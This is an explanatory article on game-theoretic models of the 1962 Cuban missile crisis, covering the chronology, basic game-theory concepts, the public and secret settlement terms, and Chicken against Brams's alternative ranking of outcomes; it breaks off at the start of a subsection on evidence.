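# Game-theoretic models of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis

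## The thirteen days and the basic terms of game theory

The Cuban missile crisis was a confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union in October 1962 over nuclear missiles that the Soviets had secretly shipped to Cuba. By the usual American count it lasted thirteen days, from 16 October, when President John F. Kennedy learned of the missiles, to 28 October, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw them. It was the closest the two countries came to nuclear war. Since the 1960s the crisis has been a favourite example among game theorists, who use mathematics to study decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

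A game-theoretic model reduces a few crowded weeks to a handful of moves. Choosing and ordering those moves takes some judgement, so this section gives the dated events first.

### From the secret deployment to the end of the blockade

Fidel Castro took power in Cuba in 1959. In April 1961 a force of Cuban exiles, trained and directed by the United States, landed at the Bay of Pigs, and Castro's troops quickly defeated it. That November Kennedy authorised Operation Mongoose, a covert programme to overthrow Castro. In April 1962 American Jupiter medium-range nuclear missiles became operational in Turkey. Chang and Kornbluh (1998), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a documentary history with a day-by-day chronology, trace the Cuban deployment to the end of that month, when Khrushchev was on holiday in the Crimea, across the Black Sea from the Jupiters. According to Soviet sources, he wanted to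 strengthen a nuclear force that lagged far behind the American one and to deter an invasion of Cuba. He also resented that the United States kept missiles on the Soviet perimeter but denied the Soviet Union the same right. Castro agreed to take the missiles on 30 May. Soviet planners proposed twenty-four launchers for medium-range missiles and sixteen for intermediate-range ones. Forty-two medium-range missiles reached Cuba, but no intermediate-range ones did.

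Khrushchev kept the deployment secret, although Che Guevara, then Castro's minister of industries, urged him at the end of August to announce it openly. Soviet ships had been leaving the Black Sea since mid-July under false declarations of their destinations, and on 15 September the *Poltava* docked at Mariel, apparently with the first of the missiles. On 4 September the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, assured the president's brother, Attorney General Robert Kennedy, that no offensive weapons would go to Cuba. Dobrynin's own government had not told him of the plan. A Soviet government statement repeated the assurance a week later. President Kennedy warned publicly on 4 September, and again on 13 September, that he would not tolerate an offensive base on the island.

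A U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October, and analysts identified them the next day. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, heard that evening but let the president sleep, and told him at 8:45 a.m. on 16 October. Kennedy assembled about fourteen advisers before noon, and the group became known as ExComm.

Over the next five days the advisers considered almost everything from inaction to invasion. Bundy at first favoured doing nothing, as Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) note in *We haven't got but one more day*, their study of the crisis. Others wanted to begin with diplomacy, by a private warning or an emissary to Khrushchev and Castro, but a warning would give Soviet crews time to make the missiles ready. A naval blockade would stop further deliveries, but the former secretary of state Dean Acheson complained that it would do nothing about the missiles already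 on the island. An air strike could mean a "surgical" attack on the missile sites alone or a campaign against every important military target in Cuba. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, thought the small version so ineffective that they preferred no military action to it, and the large version led naturally to invasion. Where a later table has a single cell for "air strike", that cell covers this whole range. Slantchev (2004) gives another argument for the blockade in *National Security Strategy*, his lecture notes on the crisis, which is that it left the next step to Khrushchev, whose captains would have to choose whether to break the line.

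Kennedy settled on the blockade on 20 October, though he kept the air strike in reserve, and announced it on television on the evening of Monday 22 October. He demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles and promised that any nuclear missile fired from Cuba would bring "a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union". Under international law a blockade presupposes a state of war, so the administration called it a "quarantine"; most modellers call it the blockade. It came into force on Wednesday 24 October. By that afternoon Soviet ships had begun to turn back, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume XI*, a digest of official documents on the crisis. The Presidium, the top decision-making body of the Soviet Communist Party, had ordered ships with the most sensitive cargo to stop or turn around, while some ships carrying oil and other civilian goods sailed on.

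Khrushchev then wrote two letters in two days. The private one, dated Friday 26 October, reached the US embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m., and the embassy's translation survives in the *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962). Khrushchev offered to declare that Soviet ships would carry no more arms to Cuba. He added that if Kennedy declared that the United States would not invade the island or support an invasion, Soviet military specialists would no longer be needed there. Modellers usually code this as an offer to withdraw the missiles, and Kennedy's advisers took it that way, but he did not explicitly promise this in the letter. In the public *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 27, 1962*, he explicitly offered to remove the weapons that Kennedy called offensive if the United States removed its "analogous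 means" from Turkey.

On Saturday 27 October, the worst day of the crisis, a Soviet surface-to-air missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, and US officers prepared an air strike for early the next week. That evening Kennedy answered Friday's private letter, not the public one. He accepted what the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, calls the letter's "implicit terms", a US pledge not to invade Cuba in exchange for the missiles' removal. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that the United States would remove the missiles if the Soviet Union did not, and secretly assured him that the Jupiters would leave Turkey.

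On Sunday 28 October Soviet radio broadcast Khrushchev's acceptance. Kennedy replied to the broadcast because the official text had not yet reached him, as he explained in the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962). Soviet diplomats reported that all forty-two missiles had left Cuba by 8 November. Kennedy kept the blockade until 20 November, when Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his IL-28 bombers as well.

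Some dates in the literature are unreliable. Dixit and colleagues put the public letter on "Saturday, October 26", but the 26th was a Friday. The error doesn't affect their model, which treats each day as one step. They also date the start of the withdrawal to 20 November, twelve days after the missiles had gone, when only the bombers were still at issue. Slantchev dates the turning of the ships to 25 October, but the first ships turned on the 24th. Even the State Department's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*, a short narrative for the general reader, has the private letter leaving Moscow in the middle of the night. The order of events on the last weekend matters more than these errors. In most models, the Soviet Union withdraws in response to an American threat. But Dixit and colleagues, drawing on historians who have used Soviet records, report that Khrushchev had decided to back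 down before Robert Kennedy's message reached him, and that the message only reinforced his decision.

### Players, payoffs and trees

A *player* is anyone whose choices the model includes, whether a person or a whole government treated as a single decision-maker. A *strategy* is a complete plan for what the player would do at every point where it might have to choose, including points that are never reached. The players' strategies together produce an *outcome*, and each player assigns a number, its *payoff*, to every outcome.

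*Cuban Missile Crisis*, an undated set of lecture slides from the University of Georgia, reduces the crisis to two decisions. The United States either threatens the Soviet Union or stays silent about the missiles. If it threatens, the Soviet Union either withdraws or defies the threat. A *game tree* shows the players' choices in the order they make them. In each pair below, the American payoff comes first and the Soviet payoff second.

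```
US --- stays silent ------------------> (-2, 2)
 |
 +---- threatens --- USSR --- withdraws --> (1, -4)
                      |
                      +------ defies -----> (-10, -8)
```

*Ordinal* payoffs only rank the outcomes. Read this way, the United States in the tree likes a Soviet withdrawal best and war least, while the Soviet Union would most like to keep its missiles without war but would rather withdraw than fight. *Cardinal* payoffs also measure how much better one outcome is than another, so a drop from −2 to −10 is four times as large a loss as a drop from 2 to 0. Many models of the crisis need only rankings, but a model that involves probabilities needs cardinal payoffs.

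*Backward induction* solves a tree by starting with the last decision and working towards the first. Once the United States has threatened, the Soviet Union withdraws, because its payoff is −4 if it withdraws and −8 if it doesn't. The United States can foresee this, so it threatens, which gives it 1, rather than staying silent, which gives it −2. The solution is a threat followed by a withdrawal.

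The same game also fits into a table, with the American strategies in the rows and the Soviet ones in the columns.

| | USSR: withdraw if the US threatens | USSR: defy if the US threatens |
|---|---|---|
| **US: threaten** | 1, −4 | −10, −8 |
| **US: stay silent** | −2, 2 | −2, 2 |

A *Nash equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The top left cell is an equilibrium because the United States would drop from 1 to −2 by staying silent, and the Soviet Union from −4 to −8 by defying. The bottom right cell is also an equilibrium. If the Soviet Union plans to defy, the United States does better with silence (−2) than with a threat (−10). As long as the United States stays silent, planning to defy does not lower the Soviet Union's payoff, because the plan is never carried out.

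The second equilibrium rests on a Soviet plan that the Soviet leaders would not carry out if the moment came, since by then withdrawing would be the better choice. A table does not show this problem because it has no order of moves. Game theorists deal with it by looking at *subgames*, the parts of a tree that begin at a single decision and could stand as games of their own. An equilibrium is *subgame perfect* if its strategies form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. In this tree, only the equilibrium in which the threat is followed by withdrawal is subgame perfect, and backward induction gives the same result.

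So far each side has known exactly what the other wants. In 1962 neither did. In a game of *incomplete information* at least one player does not know another's payoffs, and the usual device is to let the uncertain player face several possible *types* of opponent. The Georgia slides add a hard type of Soviet leadership, for which withdrawal is worth −8 and defiance −4. Hard leaders would defy a threat, so against them the United States should keep quiet. If the Americans think that the leaders are hard with probability *p*, and soft otherwise, a threat is worth on average

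−10*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 − 11*p*,

while silence is worth −2 against either type. A threat is the better choice when 1 − 11*p* is greater than −2, that is, when *p* is below 3/11, or about 27%.

The president's best choice depends on the exact payoffs, not just their ranking. If war costs the United States 7 instead of 10, the ranking stays the same, but the threshold rises to 3/8. An American president who thought the chance of defiance was one in three should stay silent if war costs 10 and threaten if it costs 7. Kennedy, by one well-known account, put the chance of war "between one out of three and even". He was not estimating the proportion of hard leaders in the model, but suppose we use his figure for it. At even odds, the threat makes sense only if war scores better than −5, on a scale where letting the missiles stay scores −2. It is hard to believe that anyone in the White House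 thought nuclear war so mild. More likely, the all-or-nothing threat in the tree is a poor picture of what Kennedy did.

The last term is the most demanding. A player who does not know its opponent's type can learn from what the opponent does, and the opponent knows this. Suppose, to go a little beyond the slides, that the Americans begin by thinking the Soviet leaders hard with probability 1/5, and that before choosing they see whether Soviet ships keep sailing towards Cuba, which costs the Soviet side nothing in itself. If hard leaders always sail on and soft ones do so half the time, then by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the sight of advancing ships should raise the American estimate to

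(1/5) ÷ (1/5 + 4/5 × 1/2) = 1/3.

That is above 3/11, so the Americans would back off. But if the Americans backed off whenever ships advanced, soft leaders would always send their ships on. The Americans would then learn nothing from the advance, their estimate would stay at 1/5, and they would threaten after all.

A *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* is a set of strategies and beliefs without this kind of contradiction. Every player does the best it can at each move, given what it believes, and the beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. In one such equilibrium of the example, both types sail on. The Americans would take turning back as a sign of soft leaders, and they threaten whether or not the fleet turns back. Soft leaders withdraw after the threat, and hard ones defy it.

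### Explaining an event by an equilibrium

When modellers say they have explained the outcome of the crisis, they normally mean that it is an equilibrium of a game that describes the situation reasonably well. In other words, neither side had a reason to act differently, given what each could do, wanted and knew. The political scientist William Riker made the strongest version of this claim, that an equilibrium outcome had to happen under the prior conditions.

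That strong claim depends heavily on where the payoffs come from. Nobody has measured how much Khrushchev minded withdrawing. If a modeller infers the payoffs from what the two leaders did, the equilibrium only reproduces the behaviour used to set them. The explanation is more convincing when some independent evidence supports the preferences, such as what the leaders said in private before they had to choose.

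It also has much less force when a game has several equilibria. In the game in the table above, Nash equilibrium can "explain" a Soviet withdrawal under threat, but it could have explained Kennedy staying silent and the missiles remaining just as well. The two equilibria are not *equivalent*, because they give the players different payoffs. They are also not *interchangeable*, because if the United States plays its part in one (threaten) and the Soviet Union plays its part in the other (defy), the result is war, which is not an equilibrium. Explaining an outcome with such a model therefore requires a further reason why the players arrived at that equilibrium, and much of the technical work in the literature has gone into supplying one. Subgame perfection leaves only one equilibrium here, but in many games more than one survives that test.

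Even a model with a single equilibrium may explain only part of the crisis. Frank Zagare, a political scientist who has reviewed half a century of these models and built one himself, asks whether each one explains why the Soviet Union sent the missiles, why the United States limited its response to a blockade when an air strike or an invasion was available, and why the crisis ended without war.

The Georgia tree does poorly by this standard. It explains the absence of war by saying that the Soviet leaders were soft, or at least that the Americans thought so and turned out to be right. But that describes a one-sided American win, where most historians see a compromise. The tree can't explain why the American response was limited, because "threaten" is the only thing the United States can do besides nothing. It also can't explain why the Soviets put missiles in Cuba, because the missiles are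 already there when it begins.

The game tree can be extended to include an earlier move, in which the Soviet Union chooses whether to send the missiles. Not sending them is worth 0 to it. If everyone knows everyone's payoffs and the Soviet leaders are soft, they can foresee that the United States will make a threat and that they will withdraw and end up with −4. So they never send the missiles, and no crisis occurs. Dixit and colleagues raise the same puzzle about any account in which a simple threat made the Soviet Union withdraw, because its leaders would have started a crisis they could foresee losing. Their answer is that the Soviet leaders must have thought the Americans might tolerate the missiles, as the Soviet Union had tolerated the Jupiters in Turkey. In the extended tree, if the Soviet leaders expect American silence with probability *q*, sending the missiles has an expected payoff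 of 2*q* − 4(1 − *q*), which is above 0 when *q* is more than two-thirds. The same threshold applies to hard leaders, since a threat also leaves them with −4.

Khrushchev does seem to have been that confident; he expected Kennedy to accept the missiles as an accomplished fact. By 19 September the *Poltava* had been in port for four days. That day, as Chang and Kornbluh record, American intelligence analysts advised that Soviet leaders would almost certainly foresee a dangerous American reaction to nuclear missiles in Cuba, and that such a deployment did not fit Soviet policy as the analysts understood it. They were right about the American reaction but wrong to think Khrushchev foresaw it.

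## What each side conceded, in public and in private

To end the crisis, the Soviet Union agreed to remove its missiles and bombers from Cuba, and the United States promised not to invade Cuba and to remove its missiles from Turkey. No single document contains all four terms. Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed on some in published letters, argued about others for weeks, and left the promise about Turkey to a private conversation. Whether the result was a victory or a compromise depends on which terms are counted.

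### The public terms

On the evening of 27 October, President Kennedy (1962), in *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26*, turned Khrushchev's loosely worded private offer into definite obligations. The Soviet Union would remove its weapons from Cuba under United Nations supervision and send no more. The United States would lift the blockade and give assurances against an invasion, but only once the UN had adequate arrangements to verify Soviet compliance. Kennedy released the letter to the press and didn't mention Turkey in it. He wrote that a settlement might open the way to an arrangement on "other armaments", referring to the public letter in which Khrushchev had asked for the Jupiters' removal, but he didn't commit to one.

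Khrushchev accepted the next morning. In the excerpts the State Department has published, he promised to dismantle the weapons, crate them and ship them home, and to let UN representatives verify the dismantling. He also wrote as though Kennedy had promised that no country in the Western Hemisphere would attack Cuba. Kennedy had said only that he was confident the other countries in the hemisphere would give similar assurances.

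Castro then refused to let the inspectors in, so American ships inspected the departing Soviet ships at sea. In *The President's News Conference* of 20 November, Kennedy (1962) said that the number of missiles leaving matched the Soviet figure, but that important parts of the understanding remained unfulfilled. By now he had attached conditions to his own promise. There would be "peace in the Caribbean" if all offensive weapons left the hemisphere and stayed out, under adequate verification, and if Cuba did not export "aggressive Communist purposes". When a reporter asked whether a formal pledge would have to wait for verification, he referred back to his statement.

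On 11 December Khrushchev asked Kennedy to drop the reservations and register both sides' commitments with the UN. Kennedy replied three days later that Cuba must also commit no aggressive acts against its neighbours, and he left the details to the negotiators. An American official who later collected these letters called the understanding implicit and "never formally buttoned down". Even so, the missiles did not return and the United States did not invade Cuba.

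The quarrel over the IL-28 bombers grew out of the word "offensive". Khrushchev's public offer covered whatever weapons Kennedy regarded as offensive so, read literally, it let Kennedy decide what to include. Soviet negotiators in New York argued that the two leaders had been discussing missiles, and that the bombers were not offensive weapons. Kennedy kept the blockade in place until Khrushchev promised to remove the bombers within thirty days. According to the University of Toronto's *November 20*, a digest of Canadian diplomatic cables, Castro consented reluctantly, on the ground that the planes were Soviet property. Most models stop at 28 October, so they leave out three more weeks of pressure. In that time the Soviet Union made another concession, while the United States publicly conceded only the lifting of the blockade, which it had already promised.

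### The conversation about Turkey

Robert Kennedy met Dobrynin at the Justice Department at 7:45 p.m. on 27 October, and each man left an account. According to the cable Dobrynin sent to Moscow that night, which the National Security Archive reprints in translation, he asked about the American missiles in Turkey. Kennedy answered that if they were the only obstacle to a settlement, the president saw no insurmountable difficulty. But he said the president could not say so publicly, because NATO had formally approved the bases and a unilateral American announcement would tear the alliance apart. He also said that removing the missiles would take at least four or five months, and that only two or three people in Washington besides himself and his brother knew of the offer.

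Robert Kennedy (1962), in *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin*, gave the secretary of state a different version. He wrote that he had told Dobrynin there could be "no quid pro quo" and that the decision belonged to NATO. In a sentence that someone crossed out by hand, he added that he had mentioned four or five months, on Rusk's instructions, and had said he was sure matters could be resolved satisfactorily in that time.

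On 28 October Khrushchev wrote privately to the president to get the promise about Turkey confirmed on paper. Dobrynin delivered the letter on the 29th, and Robert Kennedy returned it on the 30th. *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin* (Dobrynin, 1962) reports that Kennedy repeatedly confirmed the "understanding" but refused to put it in a letter, however confidential, because the letter might one day become public and wreck his political career. Kennedy's own record of the meeting, *Memorandum for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General* (Office of the Attorney General, 1962), reports that he insisted there could never be a deal over the Turkish bases and that Dobrynin agreed there was none. The memorandum's date helps to explain the difference, since it is dated 30 October, the day Kennedy refused to put the understanding in writing.

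Dobrynin's version is the better evidence, because his superiors needed to know what the Americans had offered, whereas Robert Kennedy wrote both of his memoranda on the day he was trying to keep the promise off paper. Even so, Kennedy's account of the second meeting includes the four or five months. The Jupiters left Turkey in April 1963, slightly later than that.

Bundy recalled in his 1988 memoir that the president's advisers told Robert Kennedy to make it plain that any Soviet reference to the assurance about the missiles in Turkey would make it "null and void". Dobrynin reported the demand for secrecy but no such warning, and there is none in Robert Kennedy's memorandum. So it is clear what the advisers intended, but not whether Dobrynin ever heard the warning put so bluntly.

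Dixit and colleagues write that Robert Kennedy handed Dobrynin a "tough private letter" that listed the missiles, the bombers, the no-invasion pledge and the Jupiters, and included the warning about publicity. No such letter appears in the record. The president's letter that evening was public and named neither Turkey nor the IL-28s. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, was in the room when the president gave his instructions, and he later said that Robert Kennedy was "to add orally what was not in the letter". This matters for a model of the bargain because Khrushchev could have published a letter, but the Americans could always deny a conversation.

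| Term | Where the two sides agreed it | Conditions | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles leave Cuba | Published letters, 27–28 October | UN inspection | Gone by 8 November; no inspection on the island |
| IL-28s leave Cuba | Letters in November, after a dispute over "offensive" | Removal within thirty days, observed at sea | Khrushchev agreed on 20 November; blockade lifted |
| No invasion of Cuba | Published letters, 27–28 October | Verification, no new weapons, Cuban good conduct | Never formalised; no invasion |
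| Jupiters leave Turkey | Spoken on 27 October, confirmed aloud on 30 October | Secrecy; settlement in Cuba first | Gone in April 1963 |

### How the secret came out

Kennedy started covering up his promise to remove the Jupiters on the day of the settlement. According to The Nation's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022), he telephoned his three surviving predecessors and misled each of them, telling Harry Truman "We rejected that" about the demand for the Jupiters. In December the *Saturday Evening Post* ran an inside account by two journalists who were friends of his. It popularised Rusk's remark that the two sides had been "eyeball to eyeball" and that "the other fellow just blinked". It also accused Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, of having "wanted a Munich" because he had favoured trading bases, which was more or less what Kennedy had done. Kennedy had pencilled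 the Munich line into the draft himself.

When the economist Thomas Schelling published *Arms and Influence* in 1966, the publicly known terms were a Soviet withdrawal and a hedged American promise not to invade Cuba. The Pentagon's post-mortem attributed the Soviet retreat to an "integrated use of national power" because, as the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @60* (2022) points out, only a handful of top officials knew about the missile trade.

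Robert Kennedy's memoir *Thirteen Days*, published in 1969 after his death, was the first public sign that he and Dobrynin had discussed the Jupiters. In it, he refuses any bargain but says the missiles will be gone soon after the crisis. Nigel Howard, who published his game-theoretic account in 1971, could have known this. The first volume of Khrushchev's memoirs (1970) did not mention the secret talks about the missiles. In the second (1974), Khrushchev said outright that President Kennedy had promised to remove the missiles from Turkey and Italy in exchange, though he called the pledge symbolic because the weapons were obsolete.

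For some years after that, it was Khrushchev's word against that of Kennedy's officials. In 1980, *Cuban Missile Crisis: Trading the Jupiters in Turkey*, by the historian Bernstein, used newly declassified minutes and cables, with published parts of Robert Kennedy's papers, to establish that the president had privately made a "hedged promise" to withdraw the Jupiters. Modellers in the 1980s, among them Niall Fraser, Keith Hipel and Steven Brams, could have included the Jupiters in their games if they had thought them important.

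Participants in the crisis acknowledged the private deal in the late 1980s. In 1987 the Kennedy library began to release transcripts of the president's secret tapes. The *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts* open with the advisers unsure which of Khrushchev's two letters to treat as the real offer. Bundy admitted the private assurance in 1988. In Moscow in January 1989, after some prodding from Dobrynin, Sorensen confessed that he had edited *Thirteen Days* and cut its "very explicit" account of the deal. Harrison Wagner published his model of the crisis that year. Dobrynin's cable appeared in English in 1994, in *We All Lost the Cold War*, by Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Stein. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali described the Presidium's decisions from Soviet records in 1997, and the Wilson Center in Washington put translations of the Presidium notes online in 2012. Zagare and Dixit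 and colleagues therefore had almost the whole story to work with.

### Whether the Jupiters moved Khrushchev

The Presidium's records are clipped notes taken by party officials, mainly Vladimir Malin, and they don't always name the speaker. They are still the best evidence of when Khrushchev decided to retreat and what he wanted in return.

The Soviet Presidium met at ten in the evening, Moscow time, on 22 October, before its members knew what Kennedy would announce. According to the Soviet Communist Party Central Committee's *Presidium Protocol 60* (1962), Khrushchev said that they had wanted to intimidate and restrain the United States over Cuba, not to start a war. The members considered letting Soviet troops on the island use tactical nuclear weapons against an airborne landing, but the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, urged them to wait. The next morning they recalled the more distant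 ships but let the *Aleksandrovsk*, which was carrying nuclear warheads, head for the nearest Cuban port.

Two days later Khrushchev proposed to give up the missiles. In Malin's notes, the CPSU Central Committee's *Presidium Protocol 61* (1962), the Soviets would dismantle them under UN inspection in return for an American commitment "not to touch Cuba". Aleksei Serov's notes of the same meeting, the CPSU Central Committee's *Presidium Protocol No. 61* (1962), give more of the reasoning. Khrushchev denied that this was capitulation, since if the Soviets fired, the Americans would fire too. He said the Soviet Union could strike the United States from its own territory anyway, and a guarantee would save Cuba for another two or three years. He also toyed with leaving some of the missiles behind. Everyone present endorsed the plan. Neither set of notes mentions Turkey.

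By 27 October, Khrushchev had begun to doubt that the Americans would attack at all. The CPSU Central Committee's *Presidium Protocol 62* (1962) records him saying that if the Soviet Union also got rid of the American bases in Turkey and Pakistan, "then we will end up victorious". He then dictated the public letter, which included the demand about Turkey but not the one about Pakistan. He was trying to improve on terms that he and his colleagues had already found acceptable.

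On 28 October, Khrushchev went back to his smaller demand, an American pledge not to invade Cuba. The CPSU Central Committee's *Presidium Protocol 63* (1962) begins with an order to retaliate if the Americans attacked and an agreement to dismantle the missiles. Khrushchev dictated his letter to Kennedy at that session. Dobrynin's report on his meeting with Robert Kennedy is listed only under a continuation of the session later that day. Malin's notes give no clock times, so the report could in principle have arrived while Khrushchev could still change his mind, but they contain no sign that anyone was waiting for it.

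Khrushchev's memoirs are the main evidence on the other side. In them he called Dobrynin's report the climax of the crisis, but he remembered it as a plea for help from a president who feared that his generals might overthrow him. The Jupiters play no part in that passage. Dobrynin had reported more mildly that some of the generals were "itching for a fight", and Rusk thought that Khrushchev had either misunderstood the remark or deliberately misused it.

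Lebow and Stein offered a more careful argument for the meeting's importance. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that the Soviet government would "undoubtedly" retaliate in Europe if the Americans bombed the missile sites. This was a strange way to make a threat credible, because it showed how much an attack would hurt the United States. They concluded that he was asking for help in avoiding war, and that the Jupiter concession gave Khrushchev a positive reason to agree where a threat alone might have failed. This is a persuasive reading of what the Kennedys were trying to do, but the order of the Presidium's business is evidence against it as an explanation of why Khrushchev gave way.

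Kennedy may have been willing to concede more than he did. In 1987 Rusk disclosed that Kennedy had prepared a fallback on the evening of 27 October. Rusk had telephoned Andrew Cordier, a former UN official, and dictated a statement in which U Thant, the acting secretary-general, would propose a public trade of the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba. U Thant was to make the proposal only on a further signal from Washington, and none was needed because Khrushchev accepted Kennedy's terms the next morning. The account depends on Rusk's memory. Bernstein, writing before Rusk's disclosure, had warned that the documents did not show what Kennedy would have done if Khrushchev had held out. If Rusk was right, Khrushchev could have got more by waiting another day or so, but he had no way of knowing that.

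The promise about the Jupiters therefore probably did not cause the withdrawal. It may have helped Khrushchev accept his decision, and he tried at once to get the promise in writing. The no-invasion pledge and the fear of an American attack are much more likely causes. On 25 October the Presidium had named that pledge as its condition for withdrawing the missiles, and Kennedy's public letter offered it.

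### Victory, concession or compromise

The participants disagreed about who had won. On 30 October Khrushchev told the Czechoslovak leader Antonín Novotný, "I am of the opinion that we won", and credited the victory to mutual concession. The American air force chief, Curtis LeMay, thought the United States had lost because it had not attacked. Castro felt humiliated by both powers.

Schelling treated the outcome as an American win in a contest of nerve, as did Kennedy's aides Sorensen and Arthur Schlesinger in their histories of the administration. Schlesinger praised the president for measuring out force with "mathematical precision". Howard, Brams and Zagare classify the outcome as a compromise, while Dixit and colleagues classify it as a Soviet concession.

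Whether writers scored the crisis as a victory or a compromise did not follow from what they knew about the secret promise to remove the missiles from Turkey. Sorensen wrote of a victory although he had been in the room when the president approved the promise. Howard found a compromise in 1971, when the government still officially denied any deal. Dixit and colleagues knew about the Turkish missiles and still modeled the outcome as a concession by Khrushchev.

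The models differ because they define compromise in different ways. In Howard's game the United States chooses between a blockade and an air strike, and the Soviet Union between withdrawing the missiles and keeping them. The compromise is a blockade followed by withdrawal, so the Americans give up only the air strike. The game leaves out the no-invasion pledge and the Jupiters. Brams uses the same two pairs of choices. Zagare's compromise is the actual bargain, a withdrawal in exchange for a public promise and a private one. For Dixit and colleagues, a player concedes by ending the confrontation, whatever it gets in return. In their chosen payoffs, Khrushchev gets −1 and Kennedy gets 1 if Khrushchev alone concedes, and each gets 0 if both concede on the same day. These payoffs don't account for the promises about Cuba and Turkey.

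The balance of concessions also depends on the starting point. Compared with the day before Kennedy's speech, the Soviet Union lost forty-two missiles and gained two promises, that the United States would not invade Cuba and that it would remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Compared with the previous winter, before Khrushchev thought of sending missiles to Cuba, it gained the same promises and lost no missiles. The United States gave up some of its freedom to invade Cuba and some obsolete missiles that it already planned to replace with submarine-launched ones. The second comparison makes the result look much more like a trade, if prestige is left out. The public saw only an American triumph, and the Presidium made the Cuban venture one of its main charges when it dismissed Khrushchev two years later.

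Whether the crisis ended in an American victory or a compromise affects which models can explain it. The usual starting point is Chicken, a game in which each side most wants the other to yield and least wants a collision. A one-sided win is easy to derive from it: if the Soviet leaders expect the Americans to stand firm, their best reply is to yield, and if the Americans expect the Soviets to yield, their best reply is to stand firm. A settlement in which both give way is not a Nash equilibrium, because either leader would do better by conceding nothing if he expected the other to give way. Treating 1962 as an American victory therefore only requires explaining why it was Khrushchev who yielded, while treating it as a compromise requires explaining why neither side took advantage of the other's willingness to settle, which Chicken in its plain form cannot do.

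## Chicken and Brams's alternative ranking of the outcomes

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other on a narrow road. A driver who swerves loses face, and if neither swerves, both crash. Several analysts have modelled the missile crisis as a game of Chicken. Brams (2001) sets out the usual version in *Game theory and the Cuban missile crisis* in order to argue against it. In this version, each side has two options. The United States either blockades Cuba, possibly with stronger action to follow, or launches an air strike on the missiles, perhaps followed by an invasion. The Soviet Union either withdraws its missiles or maintains them. Each side ranks the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the American rank listed first.

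| Chicken | USSR: withdraw | USSR: maintain |
|---|---|---|
| **US: blockade** | Compromise (3, 3) | Soviet victory (2, 4) |
| **US: air strike** | US victory (4, 2) | Nuclear war (1, 1) |

The two one-sided victories are Nash equilibria. At the American victory, the United States would fall from 4 to 3 by switching to a blockade, and the Soviet Union from 2 to 1 by keeping its missiles. The same reasoning applies to the Soviet victory with the roles reversed. The compromise is unstable, since either side could move from 3 to 4 by taking the harder line.

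The table is symmetrical, so it gives no reason to expect one side to win rather than the other. Some theorists keep Chicken and add to it. Schelling added the risk of losing control, and Dixit and colleagues let the players choose again each day. Brams, a professor of politics at New York University, thinks Chicken's ranking of the outcomes for the United States is wrong.

### A different American ranking

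Brams keeps the same four cells but reads them differently, in a game he calls Alternative.

| Alternative | USSR: withdraw | USSR: maintain |
|---|---|---|
| **US: blockade** | Compromise (3, 3) | Soviet victory, US capitulation (1, 4) |
| **US: air strike** | "Dishonourable" US action (2, 2) | "Honourable" US action (4, 1) |

The Soviet ranks are the same in both tables. In Chicken, the United States prefers to strike if the Soviets withdraw and to blockade if they don't. Alternative reverses both preferences.

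Part of the disagreement is about what "air strike" means. If the term is taken literally, American planes in the bottom left cell bomb missiles that Soviet crews are already packing up. That outcome makes sense as a victory only if "air strike" means a threat to strike, and the Soviets give in before the planes take off. Brams takes the term literally and surmises that bombing missiles that were being withdrawn would hurt the Soviet Union less than bombing missiles it was keeping, because world opinion would condemn the Americans for it.

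With the new ranks, at each outcome one player gains by switching strategy, so Alternative has no Nash equilibrium unless the players randomise. From the compromise, the Soviets gain by keeping their missiles (3 to 4). The United States then gains by striking (1 to 4), the Soviets by withdrawing (1 to 2), and the United States by returning to the blockade (2 to 3), which leads back to the compromise.

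Brams's change to the American ranks therefore doesn't make the compromise a Nash equilibrium, and no other change to them could. As long as the Soviet ranks stay as they are, the Soviets' best reply to a blockade is to maintain the missiles, and their best reply to a strike is to withdraw them. The only American preferences that matter are then whether the United States prefers a blockade or a strike if the Soviets maintain the missiles, and which it prefers if they withdraw them, so there are four cases.

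| If the Soviets withdraw, the US prefers to | If the Soviets maintain, the US prefers to | Equilibrium without randomising |
|---|---|---|
| strike | blockade | either side's victory (Chicken) |
| blockade | strike | none (Alternative) |
| strike | strike | US victory |
| blockade | blockade | Soviet victory |

The third case is close to Sorensen and Schlesinger's account, in which the Americans were ready to fight and the Soviets were not. *Conflict among nations* (Snyder and Diesing, 1977), which tests theories of bargaining and game theory against historical crises, calls a similar structure "Called Bluff". Each side most wants the other to back down, but one would rather fight than yield and the other would rather yield than fight. Chicken has two pure-strategy equilibria, while this game has only one, in which the side willing to fight wins and the other yields.

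### The evidence for the ranks

Brams supports his changes with three statements by American leaders. *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games* (Brams and Kilgour 2017) repeats the statements with their sources and uses the same table with the Soviet Union in the rows. The statements differ considerably in what they prove.

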